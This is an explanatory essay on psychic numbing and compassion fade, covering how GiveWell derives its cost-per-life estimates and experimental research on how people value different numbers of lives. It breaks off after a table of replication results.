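# Psychic numbing and whether effective altruists should try to feel the numbers behind cost-per-life estimates

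## What psychic numbing is and the question it raises for givers

Psychic numbing is the weakening or absence of feeling in response to large numbers of victims. Psychologists have studied it through charitable donations and judgments about life-saving programmes, and some use it to explain why bystanders do so little about genocide. It also matters for anyone who uses figures to decide where to give. A donor may read that a few thousand dollars, sent to the right charity, will prevent one death, and then that malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Many readers feel almost the same after either sentence, and would feel no different if the malaria figure were a hundred thousand higher.

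Readers may go numb to these numbers for different reasons. The malaria figure is large, so the puzzle is why feeling does not grow with it. The cost of saving a life involves only one life, and people generally have no trouble feeling for one person, but the estimate does not identify anyone. Cost per life saved is the money spent on a programme divided by the number of additional deaths that analysts estimate would have occurred without it. The life in that estimate is a statistical life, meaning one expected death prevented across a group, with no way to say whose.

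### From Hiroshima survivors to newspaper readers

The term comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In April 1962, while in Japan to study Japanese youth, he visited Hiroshima. Zwigenberg (2023), in *Nuclear Minds*, describes his meeting there with the psychologist Kubo Yoshitoshi, who had observed that survivors of the atomic bomb seemed reasonably calm but showed great anxiety in response to certain stimuli. Lifton stayed, interviewed several dozen survivors, and wrote *Death in Life* about them. In Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023), he defined psychic numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel."

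Most survivors knew that people were dying all over the city, Lifton explained in History News Network's *Witness to an Extreme Century*, but they no longer felt the emotions that would ordinarily go with that knowledge. He thought this could save a person's life because it left survivors able to act, though too much of it would have immobilised them. He also thought it could be temporary. Alvarez (1970) quotes Lifton describing a reversible loss of the sense of reality that protects the survivor from losing it permanently. Lifton experienced a milder version himself. After the first few interviews he was anxious, had bad dreams and doubted that he could finish the study, but the anxiety soon eased and he could go on listening. He called this "selective professional numbing" and compared it to a surgeon's detachment.

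Lifton later applied the term to physicians at Auschwitz in *The Nazi Doctors: Medical Killing and the Psychology of Genocide*. There he treated numbing as a general category that ranges from the everyday blocking of excessive stimuli to extreme reactions in places full of death. In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview published after his death, he lists numbing among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, a diagnosis he helped to establish.

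Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, applied the term to people who had never been near a catastrophe. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) asks why good people, who will go to great lengths to rescue one child, have repeatedly ignored mass murder. Part of his answer is that death tolls fail to produce feeling, and that information without feeling does not move people to act. He credits Lifton with the term but says Lifton coined it for rescue workers, who had to stop feeling to function, though Lifton's own accounts put the survivors first. Slovic argues that numbing helped people in Hiroshima cope but leads to apathy in distant onlookers.

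A further difference is that a survivor shuts down a feeling that would otherwise be overwhelming, while the reader of a death toll, on Slovic's account, may have hardly any feeling to shut down. This matters for anyone hoping to reverse the effect, because a survivor recovers by letting the feeling back in, which may not work for a reader who had little feeling to begin with. Both cases still involve a gap between knowing and feeling, and given Lifton's remark about everyday blocking, some readers may also be defending themselves.

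Slovic explains the idea to general readers with candles. In a dark room, the first candle makes a great difference, the second makes less, and the 31st makes almost no visible difference. Similarly, Slovic writes in *Psychic Numbing* that hearing of 200 threatened lives does not distress people twice as much as hearing of 100. Arithmetic of Compassion's web page *Psychic Numbing* refers readers to Adam Smith, who wrote about the effect in 1759, long before it had this name. Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China, makes some melancholy reflections, and sleeps soundly, though the prospect of losing his little finger would have kept him awake. Smith added that the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger, so his judgment of what is right doesn't match the strength of his feelings.

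Slovic's 2007 paper was about genocide. A reviewer objected that far more people die preventable deaths from poverty, starvation and disease than had died in Darfur, the region of Sudan where mass killing was then under way. Slovic agreed that the psychology clearly has implications for those deaths, but he kept to genocide because people carry it out and could in principle be stopped. Most cost-per-life estimates concern the kinds of deaths the reviewer described.

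### Four narrower effects

The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. In 2007 Slovic used "psychic numbing" for a curve on which concern falls as the number of victims grows. In *Valuing life* (2024), Slovic uses it for a curve that rises and then flattens, and calls the falling curve "compassion fade" or "compassion collapse". It is simplest to use "psychic numbing" for both curves and keep separate names for the more specific findings.

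Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked students to imagine they were government officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. About 44% of the students said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, and 14% said it was better to save those in the larger one.

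Scope insensitivity means that people's response barely changes as the number helped varies. A donor is insensitive to scope if they would give $50 to protect children from malaria whether the appeal mentioned 200 children or 20,000. In *Scope insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) apply the term to how people intuitively value human lives in public policy.

The identifiable victim effect is a greater willingness to help a specific, identified person than to help unidentified or statistical victims. It does not require large numbers. Slovic's example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who fell 22 feet into an abandoned well shaft, and the world watched for two and a half days while rescuers dug her out. A safety programme expected to prevent one such death somewhere in the country would save as many lives without attracting an audience.

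Compassion fade is a fall in feeling or helping as the number of victims rises. It is stronger than scope insensitivity because people respond less to many victims than to one, rather than equally. Slovic describes Israeli experiments in which the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked for donations towards treating either one sick child or a group of eight. Both cases needed about $300,000, but people gave far more to a single child than to the group.

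The result depends on whether people see the options separately or together. Those donors were making a separate evaluation, in which each saw one appeal and judged it alone. In joint evaluation, a person judges several options side by side. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, 69% chose the seven. So people who respond weakly to a large group may still know that it contains more children. Most charity appeals reach donors one at a time, whereas an analyst comparing programmes evaluates them jointly.

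None of these four effects is quite the same as an absence of feeling. A donor with $50 to spare will give $50 whether the appeal mentions 200 children or 20,000, and may cry over both. A student who favours the smaller refugee camp may simply like solving a larger share of a problem. Choices and payments are rather indirect evidence about feeling, so studies that also ask people what they felt are more useful for this question.

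### Effective altruism and why it works with numbers

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members try to work out how to help others as much as possible with their money and time, and then do it. It took shape and got its name around 2010, drawing on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to do far more to prevent deaths from poverty abroad. Many members pledge at least a tenth of their income. They rely on numbers partly because two charities can make equally moving appeals yet differ many times over in what they achieve per dollar, and a donor thousands of miles away can't see the difference. To help donors compare, organisations such as GiveWell research charities and publish estimates of what it costs them to save a life. The other reason is moral. Effective altruists generally hold that a stranger's life matters as much as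 anyone else's, and if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. In this report, "multiplying" means deciding in this way, by taking the value of one life times the number of lives, whatever one feels.

People can calculate how many lives a donation would save without feeling anything about those lives, and effective altruists disagree about whether this is a strength or a loss. Some regard feeling as a poor guide and use the numbers to correct it. Others worry that a giver who treats deaths as entries in a spreadsheet will lose the motive for giving, or has already failed to take in what the figures represent. This last worry involves the idea of a fitting emotion, one that correctly represents its object. Fear of a dangerous dog is fitting, for example, even when it makes a bite more likely. Whether an emotion is fitting is a separate question from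 whether it is useful, so showing that grief about malaria is useful would not show that it is fitting, or the reverse.

### Affect, empathic distress and compassion

"Feeling" refers to at least three things in this research. The most basic is affect, the quick positive or negative feeling that accompanies a thought or an image. It need not involve anyone else's suffering. Slovic notes that affect comes quickly with a word like "treasure" or "hate", and that people are not always conscious of it.

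Empathic distress is suffering at another's suffering, while compassion is warm concern with a wish to relieve that suffering. When two people look at a photograph of a starving child, one might feel sick and upset and want to turn the page, while the other feels tenderness and looks for a way to help. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll et al., 2014) draws roughly this distinction. It treats compassion as a mainly positive state, directed at the other person, that leads people to help. What it calls personal distress is a negative, self-focused state that can lead people either to help or to withdraw.

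They also suggest that a larger number of victims can increase personal distress. If that is right, a giver facing a huge death toll may feel less compassion but more discomfort, which is hardly what people usually mean by numbness. Studies on this topic also measure different feelings. Kogut and Ritov asked people how worried, upset and sad they were, while an early experiment by Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic asked donors how positive they felt about donating. Advice to "feel more" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which feeling, since a method that increases distress might not increase compassion.

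### Three senses of feeling the numbers

There is a second ambiguity, in the phrase "feeling the numbers" itself. Let f(N) be the strength of a person's feeling on learning of N victims. Someone who wants givers to feel the numbers could be asking for any of the following:

- Matching: intensity in proportion to the number, so that f(N) = N × f(1). A thousand deaths should feel a thousand times as bad as one.
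- Ranking: feeling more for more, so that f(N) is greater than f(M) whenever N is greater than M. The size of the gap does not matter.
- One-life feeling: feeling vividly what one life is and leaving the rest to arithmetic. This asks for a strong f(1) and makes no demand on f(N) for larger groups.

Suppose that feeling grew with the square root of the number of victims. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would then feel 100 times as bad as a single death. Feelings would still rank disasters correctly, because more deaths would always feel worse, but they would fall far short of matching the death toll, with each victim receiving a hundredth of the feeling that a lone victim would get. Under compassion fade, feeling falls as the number of victims rises, so the ranking fails too. Neither pattern weakens the feeling for a single victim.

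Most people who write about the problem seem to have matching in mind, and they usually say it cannot be done. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, thinking about nuclear war, said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." The writer Annie Dillard joked that to get a feel for the population of China, you need only take yourself in all your complexity and multiply by 1,198,500,000. Ranking is more modest, but it also has limits in practice. Slovic doubts that people would feel much difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88 if they considered each prospect separately, so at best a person might rank numbers that are far apart.

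Feeling something for one life looks the easiest, given how readily people respond to a single child. But the life in a cost-per-life estimate is statistical, so the giver has no actual child to picture and has to imagine a typical person or borrow the story of someone the programme may never have reached.

An argument that works for one sense of "feeling the numbers" can fail for another. The objection that nobody could bear the grief of hundreds of thousands of deaths is strong against matching but barely applies to one-life feeling. The argument that emotions should represent the world correctly supports matching, or at least ranking, because a person who feels one death keenly and nothing more for the next thousand doesn't meet that standard. A fundraiser who only needs donors to care enough to give might be content with one-life feeling.

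### The three questions

Three questions follow. Do people's feelings fail to scale with the number of lives, and if so, do they level off or decline as the number grows? Can anything make them scale, or at least make them stronger? Should givers try to change their feelings in either way?

Experiments can test whether feelings scale with the number of lives at stake and whether people can change them, but not whether givers should try. Stronger feelings might be easy to produce and still make people give worse, by drawing money towards whoever has the most affecting photograph. Feeling might also be worth cultivating for one life at a time, even if it cannot scale. Slovic hoped that vivid reporting could make distant deaths feel real, but he did not trust feeling alone and looked to law and institutions as well. The answer may also depend on the giver. Feeling might give someone who has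 never donated a reason to start. For someone who already gives a tenth of their income according to the best available estimates, the case for feeling more has to rest on something else, such as whether the giving will last, or whether indifference to so many deaths is a fault in itself.

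## What a cost-per-life estimate measures

To feel something about a figure like $4,000 per life, a person has to know what it measures. The best-known estimates come from GiveWell. GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through its four "Top Charities" at between $3,500 and $5,500, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. It also gives the much lower cost of what each charity provides.

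| Programme | Charity | Cost of each item | Cost per life saved | Items per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 | about 920 nets |
| Malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child treated | $4,000 | about 570 children |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 | about 31 infants |
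| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child | $3,500 | about 1,750 children |

The figures in the last column are approximate because each is one rounded cost divided by another. The number of children per life saved is far lower for New Incentives, partly because GiveWell counts only infants who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated.

Donors see both kinds of price together in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, where they choose what to fund. "About $7 to protect a child from malaria" comes just before the $4,000 per life. A charity's own appeal may give only the smaller one. In *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation tells its supporters that every $2 buys a net and every net protects two people. The $2 is the price of the net alone, while GiveWell's $6 is the cost of getting one to a household. The two people under the net are easy to picture, but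 protecting them doesn't mean saving two lives, because most people who sleep without a net don't die of malaria.

### From 498 children to one life

Donors often ask GiveWell how saving a life can cost thousands of dollars when the medicine costs $7. GiveWell (2024) answers with an example from Nigeria, where Malaria Consortium gives children under five a monthly course of antimalarial medicine during the months when malaria is most common. GiveWell traces $3,000 of a $6.4 million grant it approved in 2023.

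1. Delivering one monthly course costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. Children need four or five courses depending on the state, 4.4 on average, so the money protects 498 children for a full season.
3. Without the medicine, 4.1 children would die of malaria in a year. This count includes older children nearby, who take no medicine but catch less malaria when the younger ones are protected.
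4. About 70% of malaria deaths happen in the high season, which makes 2.9 deaths that the medicine could prevent.
5. The medicine reduces those deaths by 46%, which prevents 1.3 of them.
6. Some other funders will respond to the donation by moving their own money out of malaria medicine. After an adjustment for this, the donation saves 1.0 life.

The calculation can be written as a single division. Let *c* be the cost of protecting one child for a season, *d* the yearly malaria deaths expected per treated child, *s* the share of those deaths that fall in the season, *e* the share of seasonal deaths that the medicine prevents, and *a* the share of the benefit left after other funders react. Then:

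cost per life saved = *c* / (*d* × *s* × *e* × *a*)

In the Nigerian example this is $6.02 / (0.0082 × 0.70 × 0.46 × 0.77), or about $3,000. The result is much larger than the cost of the medicine mainly because *d* is so small. Even where malaria is very common, more than 99 in 100 of these children would not have died of it that year.

Most of the expected deaths also happen anyway. Of the 4.1, about 1.2 fall outside the season and another 1.6 fall within it despite the medicine, so a donor who imagines every child in the village surviving is mistaken. Imagining only that one child is saved is also wrong, because the money prevents many infections that would not have killed anyone but could have caused anaemia or lasting cognitive damage. It may also raise what the children earn as adults. GiveWell attributes 20% to 35% of the programme's modelled benefits in Nigeria to higher earnings,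 which are not counted in the cost per life.

### Measurement and judgment

GiveWell is much more certain of some steps than others. Its *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets out the evidence for each. The costs are the most certain, since they come from Malaria Consortium's spending and from surveys of how many children received the medicine (78% of those targeted in Nigeria between 2018 and 2021). But the number of children targeted comes from government data that may be based on an old census.

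Across randomised trials, the medicine reduced malaria cases by 75%. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases. The 46% in the Nigerian example is lower, presumably because it also covers the older children who didn't take the medicine. In one large study of programmes run outside trial conditions, cases fell by only about 25% to 55%. GiveWell doesn't know why the effect was smaller, and still considers the trials the better guide.

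The number of children who would have died is much less certain. Countries with a lot of malaria keep poor records of causes of death, so GiveWell relies on modelled estimates from the Global Burden of Disease project. For every death directly due to malaria, it then adds 0.75 deaths from other causes, a "highly uncertain best guess", because malaria control often reduces deaths by more than the number directly due to malaria. For Burkina Faso, its staff's middle range for the yearly death rate is 0.31% to 0.95%, and that alone could make the programme from 8 to 25 times as cost-effective as handing out cash. The 70% share for the high season is another rough estimate.

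The last step, the reaction of other funders, is the most speculative because nobody can observe what they would have done. GiveWell estimates a 10% to 65% chance, depending on the place, that someone else would have paid for the programme. It bases this on funding trends and conversations with governments and donors.

In guidance updated in September 2026, GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. It uses them mostly to find large differences between programmes. Its checks on past grants show how far off the estimates can be. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) describes a grant that turned out about twice as cost-effective as staff had expected, partly because dollars bought more in cash transfers and wages. GiveWell has also revised estimates down. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths among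 young children on average, but GiveWell now assumes a reduction of between 1% and 11% in the places it models.

This uncertainty is a problem for matching, the idea that feeling should grow in proportion to the number of lives. If the true number saved could easily be half or double the estimate, a feeling matched exactly to the estimate would be more precise than the evidence. Feeling about a single life doesn't have this problem, because a child's death is equally bad whether preventing it costs $3,000 or $6,000.

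### Average cost, marginal cost and other people's money

The published figures are averages, but the effect of a new donation depends on what the charity can do with the next dollar. GiveWell explains the difference with a hypothetical case in which the Against Malaria Foundation could distribute nets in two areas of Nigeria. In the area with more malaria, $1 million would save 200 lives at $5,000 each. In the other, $2 million would save 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but that isn't the cost in either area. If the charity has already raised the first million, the next gift goes to the second area, where saving a life costs $8,000.

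Real grants vary in the same way. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium for the same kind of programme. It estimated about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo, where treating a child cost twice as much.

Saving a life with a donation today may well cost more than the published averages. GiveWell expects costs to rise as it fully funds the cheapest opportunities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), GiveWell has already lowered its minimum standard for grants from eight times to six times the good done per dollar by giving cash to very poor people. A grant that only just qualifies can now do three quarters as much good per dollar as one that only just qualified before.

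A gift also changes where other people's money goes, which GiveWell calls "funging" (from "fungible"). Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to allocate. The best available use is vitamin A supplements, which need $5 million, and the next best is nets, which need $20 million. If a donor gives $50 to the vitamin A charity, GiveWell gives that charity $50 less and spends the money on nets. The gift therefore adds $50 to spending on nets and nothing to spending on vitamin A. GiveWell tries to account in its estimates for governments and outside funders that move their money, as in the last step of the Nigerian example, but its published cost for each charity leaves out this shifting within its own funds.

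So a donor who tries to picture the people they have helped may picture the wrong ones. The child who takes the vitamin A capsule might have received it anyway, and the child who is better off because of the gift might be one who sleeps under a bed net in another country.

### A tenth of an expected death

At $4,000 per life, a $400 donation prevents a tenth of a death in expectation. The fraction describes a small chance of preventing one death, or the average result of many such donations.

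If the deaths prevented are rare and independent, a gift that prevents one death on average has about a 37% chance of preventing none, the same chance of preventing exactly one, and a 26% chance of preventing two or more. A $400 gift has roughly a 90% chance of preventing none. Someone who gives $400 every year for ten years has about a 63% chance of preventing at least one death, if the cost per death prevented stays constant. For a $6.4 million grant, this random variation nearly averages out, and the remaining doubt is whether GiveWell's assumptions are right.

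A donor never learns which children a donation saved. When rescuers pulled Jessica McClure out of the well, everyone could see whom they had saved. After a malaria season in Nigeria, several hundred children are alive, and nobody, including their parents, can tell which of them would have died without the programme. National totals also don't show how many deaths the programme prevented, since malaria deaths can rise for other reasons at the same time.

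Some fundraisers try to make the statistical life sound like a particular one. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955*, an appeal for malaria charities, tells donors that saving a child's life costs $5,000 on average, then adds "Not abstractly." This is partly true, because every death that a programme prevents is the death of a particular child. But $5,000 buys an expected result, so a given donation of that size may not save a child, and if it does, the donor will never know who the child is.

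A donor who finds a tenth of a death hard to picture could think about the treatment instead. At $7 a child, $400 pays for about 57 children to take malaria medicine for a season. A health worker visits them at home, and the gift lowers each child's risk of death. But this leaves out how much is at stake, and it might encourage donors to prefer whichever charity reaches the most children. For the same money, vitamin A would reach more than fifty times as many children as vaccination, although GiveWell's estimates of their cost per life differ by less than a third.

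### The price of a life and its value

The low price may also affect how people feel, because they may take it as a measure of what a life is worth. Nate Soares, a writer associated with effective altruism, argues in *The value of a life*, on his blog Minding Our Way, that if $4,000 saves a child, it doesn't follow that a child is worth about that much, roughly the price of an old car.

Soares tells a story about villagers who never age and who would do almost anything to save one another. A dragon arrives, demands a yearly gold tax from each villager that rises with age, and eats anyone who cannot pay. The villagers dig with their bare hands until they collapse. The dragon eats ten of them in the first year and fifty in the second. In the third year they stop to make tools and recover their strength, and lose a hundred, but in the fourth they lose only two. Over time the village becomes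 a civilisation devoted to paying the tax. It still makes films, because people with good morale dig more gold. The citizens can now calculate that saving one more life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets.

Alice, one of the citizens, concludes that a life is worth the pleasure of a thousand people watching a film. Bob answers that no one can put a price on a life. Soares thinks each is half right. Anyone with limited money who wants to save as many people as possible has to act on the price, because spending more than necessary on one person means letting others die. But the price depends on the dragon. Without it, the citizens would give up far more than a thousand films to save a friend, even though the friend would be the same person.

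Real prices support Soares's distinction between what it costs to save a life and what that life is worth. He puts the cost at a few million dollars in rich countries and a few thousand in poor ones, and it would be absurd to infer that a life in a rich country is worth a thousand times as much. The cheap opportunities exist because nobody has yet paid for well-understood treatments. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* calculates that 87.5% of the more than four million annual deaths among children under five in low- and middle-income countries would not happen if death rates for these children matched those in rich countries.

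The cost of saving a life also changes with funding. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, wants to spend sooner because saving a life costs less now than it will once more funders support similar programmes. New pledges can therefore raise the cost of saving a Nigerian child without making that child's life more valuable. Funding cuts should have the reverse effect on cost. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in American aid spending may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. Cuts like these can leave cheap programmes without money, so the next life may become cheaper to save while more people are dying.

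In GiveWell's models, analysts set the value of preventing a death separately from the cost of delivering medicine. They assign 116 units to preventing the death of a child under five, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. A cheaper supplier would not change the 116 figure.

In Soares's story, the villagers are already doing everything they can, so their losses are due to scarcity alone. In the real world, much of the gap between the price of saving a life and its value is due to neglect, since people who could afford to close more of it spend the money on other things. The story shows that a low price is compatible with a very high value, but it doesn't establish how much a life is worth. Soares's claim that lives are "nigh invaluable" depends on readers agreeing about what they would sacrifice if there were no dragon.

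His second example is harder to accept. Pressing a button has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random person, and someone offers $10 per press. Soares says to press it and give the money to save lives. At $4,000 per life, $10 prevents 0.0025 expected deaths, which is 2,500 times the expected harm. Even half a cent would prevent more expected deaths than the press causes. But this assumes that the presser donates the money and that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one. Many people reject the second assumption, and they can refuse to press the button while still accepting that a life has a price in a charity's budget. Soares replies in part that people already accept a similar risk for convenience. He estimates that driving for a year carries about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing somebody, the same risk as a hundred presses.

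Soares thinks people should be appalled by a low cost per life saved. The less it costs to save someone, the worse it is that they die for lack of the money, so a fall from $4,000 to $2,000 would be good news for donors but also a reason for more distress about the deaths that still happen. A person can feel this about the situation as a whole without knowing which child is at risk. Soares hopes readers will bring "hot fury or cold resolve" to the problem rather than guilt, but he does not make giving depend on either. He writes that people who feel no strong emotion can still care by doing the right thing, an idea also central to his essay "On Caring".

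## How judged value changes with the number of lives: models and tests

GiveWell values lives by multiplying the number of lives by a value per life, but most people have no such model and rely on their own judgment. Psychologists have proposed several curves to describe how the value people place on lives changes with the number of lives, and have tested them mainly by asking people to assess imaginary programmes.

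### Slovic's curves

In his paper on genocide, Slovic begins with a model in which value rises in proportion to the number of lives, v(N) = N, with the value of one life as the unit. He also allows for losses large enough to threaten a whole community's survival. Dickert and colleagues draw this case as a line that is straight up to some threshold and steeper beyond it, where each further life at risk counts for more than the one before. Both models are proposals about how people ought to value lives.

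The other curves describe what people may actually do. The best known comes from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its physical cause. In the 19th century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner studied the effect that Slovic illustrates with candles. S. S. Stevens later showed that a power function fits many sensations, and Slovic applies the same function to lives:

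v(N) = N^a, with a between 0 and 1

Some studies of brightness give a value of about 0.5 for a, which makes the function a square root. If that held for lives, saving 100 people would feel worth 10 times as much as saving one, and a programme would have to save four times as many people to seem twice as good. The 88th life would add √88 − √87, or about 0.05, roughly a twentieth of what the first life added.

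Slovic thought this curve could not explain indifference to genocide, because it shows concern starting strong and never dropping as deaths increase. He proposed a second curve, in which feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to fall at two, and collapses at some larger number. Dickert and colleagues write this second curve as v(N) = N^−b, with b between 0 and 1. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) describes a later proposal that combines the two, so that value rises over small numbers and collapses over large ones.

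| Lives saved | Straight line (N) | Flattening curve (N^0.5) | Falling curve (N^−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.32 from research by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani, who asked people to judge the size of wars from their death tolls. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, but that would take an exponent of 0.5.) When the researchers presented the same deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost a straight line. So the curve isn't flattened by a fixed limit on how people take in numbers of deaths.

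Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues that the curve flattens because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so going from 5 deaths to 50 moves an event past many others, while going from 50,000 to 50,045 moves it past almost none. If he is right, the curve should vary between countries. A medium-sized disaster should be more shocking in Britain, where mass deaths are rare, than in a country that has seen many.

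### Telling the curves apart

An experimenter who compares only two numbers can rule out some of these curves but not identify the right one. Suppose people value saving eight lives three times as much as saving one. That rules out the straight line, but the curve might keep rising slowly after eight or turn down at fifty. To detect a rise followed by a collapse, the experimenter needs answers for one life, a few lives and a great many.

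A report that donors gave less per victim to a larger group is not evidence of collapse, because the amount per person can fall while the total rises. On the flattening curve, the total value grows tenfold as the number of lives goes from one to 100, although the average value per life drops from 1 to 0.1.

Another difficulty is that the same curve can produce psychophysical numbing or not, depending on where people start counting. If they count lives saved, starting at zero, then saving 4,500 refugees is worth √4,500, or about 67, in a camp of any size. If they count lives lost, as in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, then saving 4,500 refugees is worth less in a larger camp. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 reduces the loss from √11,000 to √6,500, a gain of about 24. Saving 4,500 out of 250,000 reduces it from √250,000 to √245,500,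 a gain of about 4.5.

Finally, people's feelings may grow with the number of lives saved even when their ratings don't. Someone who gives the top score on a nine-point scale to a programme that saves 100 lives cannot give a higher score to one that saves 10,000. They may also be scoring each programme against others of similar size, as people do when they call a mouse large. Ratings that rise in proportion to the number of lives don't prove that feelings do too, since anyone can produce such ratings by multiplying.

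### Oiled birds

In the best-known example of a flat response, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in Atlanta what their households would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that about 2,000 birds died each year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

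If payments had followed the power function with an exponent of 0.5, the group that read about 200,000 birds would have offered around $800. The exponent that fits the actual answers is about 0.02, much lower than any in the research on brightness or on wars. People seem hardly to have used the number at all, so a dulled sense of quantity looks like the wrong explanation.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, call this valuation by prototype. Respondents picture one typical victim, an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their feeling about that picture, which doesn't include the number of birds, determines how much they would pay. If Kahneman and his coauthors are right, respondents felt for one bird but didn't multiply by the number of birds, as they should have.

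Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing Public Goods*, offer a different explanation, which is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay to feel they have done their part for a good cause, and a modest sum is enough whether the cause is small or large. If so, we can infer little from the flat payments about how people felt towards the birds. A respondent might have been far more upset by 200,000 deaths than by 2,000 and still have thought $80 was a decent contribution in either case.

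The questionnaire also told people what share of the bird population was dying, which ranged only from far below 1% to about 2%. Anyone who looked at the share instead of the count would have seen three small problems. Nobody actually had to pay, so $80 may have been little more than a way of saying that the birds mattered.

### Refugee camps and research grants

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did three studies with human lives. The first used the two cholera programmes, each of which saves 4,500 people, or 41% of the camp of 11,000 and 1.8% of the camp of 250,000. Before asking 54 economics students directly which programme was better, the researchers tested their preferences indirectly. The students compared each cholera programme separately with a road-building programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. The programme in the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one in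 the large camp −0.20.

That gap is small on a 13-point scale, but it also appeared among the 22 students who later said that neither camp was the better place to save lives. They gave the small camp 0.93 and the large one 0.41, though with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.06). The researchers considered whether students might have had practical reasons, such as riots over scarce water or faster reinfection in a crowded camp. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to help the larger camp.

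The second study made the comparison easier. In it, 162 University of Oregon students rated the benefit, from 0 to 8, of sending a water-purification plane to various camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day wherever it went. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 on average for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent the plane 93% of the time to the small camps and 59% of the time to the large ones. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly concluded that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

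Some of the planes in this study had only a 60% chance of working, and so would save 40% fewer people on average. This lowered the ratings by only 0.34 points. A larger camp lowered them by 1.92, even though the plane would save the same number of people, so the share of the camp that the plane could help had a strong effect. The study found only weak support for the more distinctive prediction of prospect theory. If people count lives lost on a flattening curve, aid that nearly ends a crisis should seem more valuable than the same aid at the start. The researchers tested this by varying how much clean water a camp already had. The students rated aid that nearly ended the crisis slightly higher (5.73 against 5.27), but were no more willing to send the plane.

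In the third study, 165 students imagined chairing a medical foundation. They considered new treatments for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. For each disease, they stated the smallest number of lives a treatment must save in a year to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% of the students demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three, with a median of 100.

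Dividing the grant by these answers gives a cost per life. The students with a constant standard would have paid up to $100,000 to save a life. Those whose standard rose with the death toll would have paid about $1,100 for a victim of the rarest disease and $100 for a victim of the most common. None of them saw their answers as a cost per life, and presumably few would have defended valuing a patient less for having a common illness.

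The researchers then gave the same students a single list of actual results to rank. One treatment would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and another 20,000 of the 290,000. Now 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, 16% ranked them by the proportion, and 24% followed neither rule.

### The replications

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in five rounds of online data collection in the United States and Britain. The table gives their results as partial eta squared, the share of variation in answers that camp size accounts for after setting aside variation due to other factors in the design.

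| Study | Original effect | Replications | Direction in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (comparing camps with other programmes) | 0.14 | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 | Opposite to the original |
| Study 2 (rating the water plane) | 0.55 | 0.62 and 0.24 | Same as the original |

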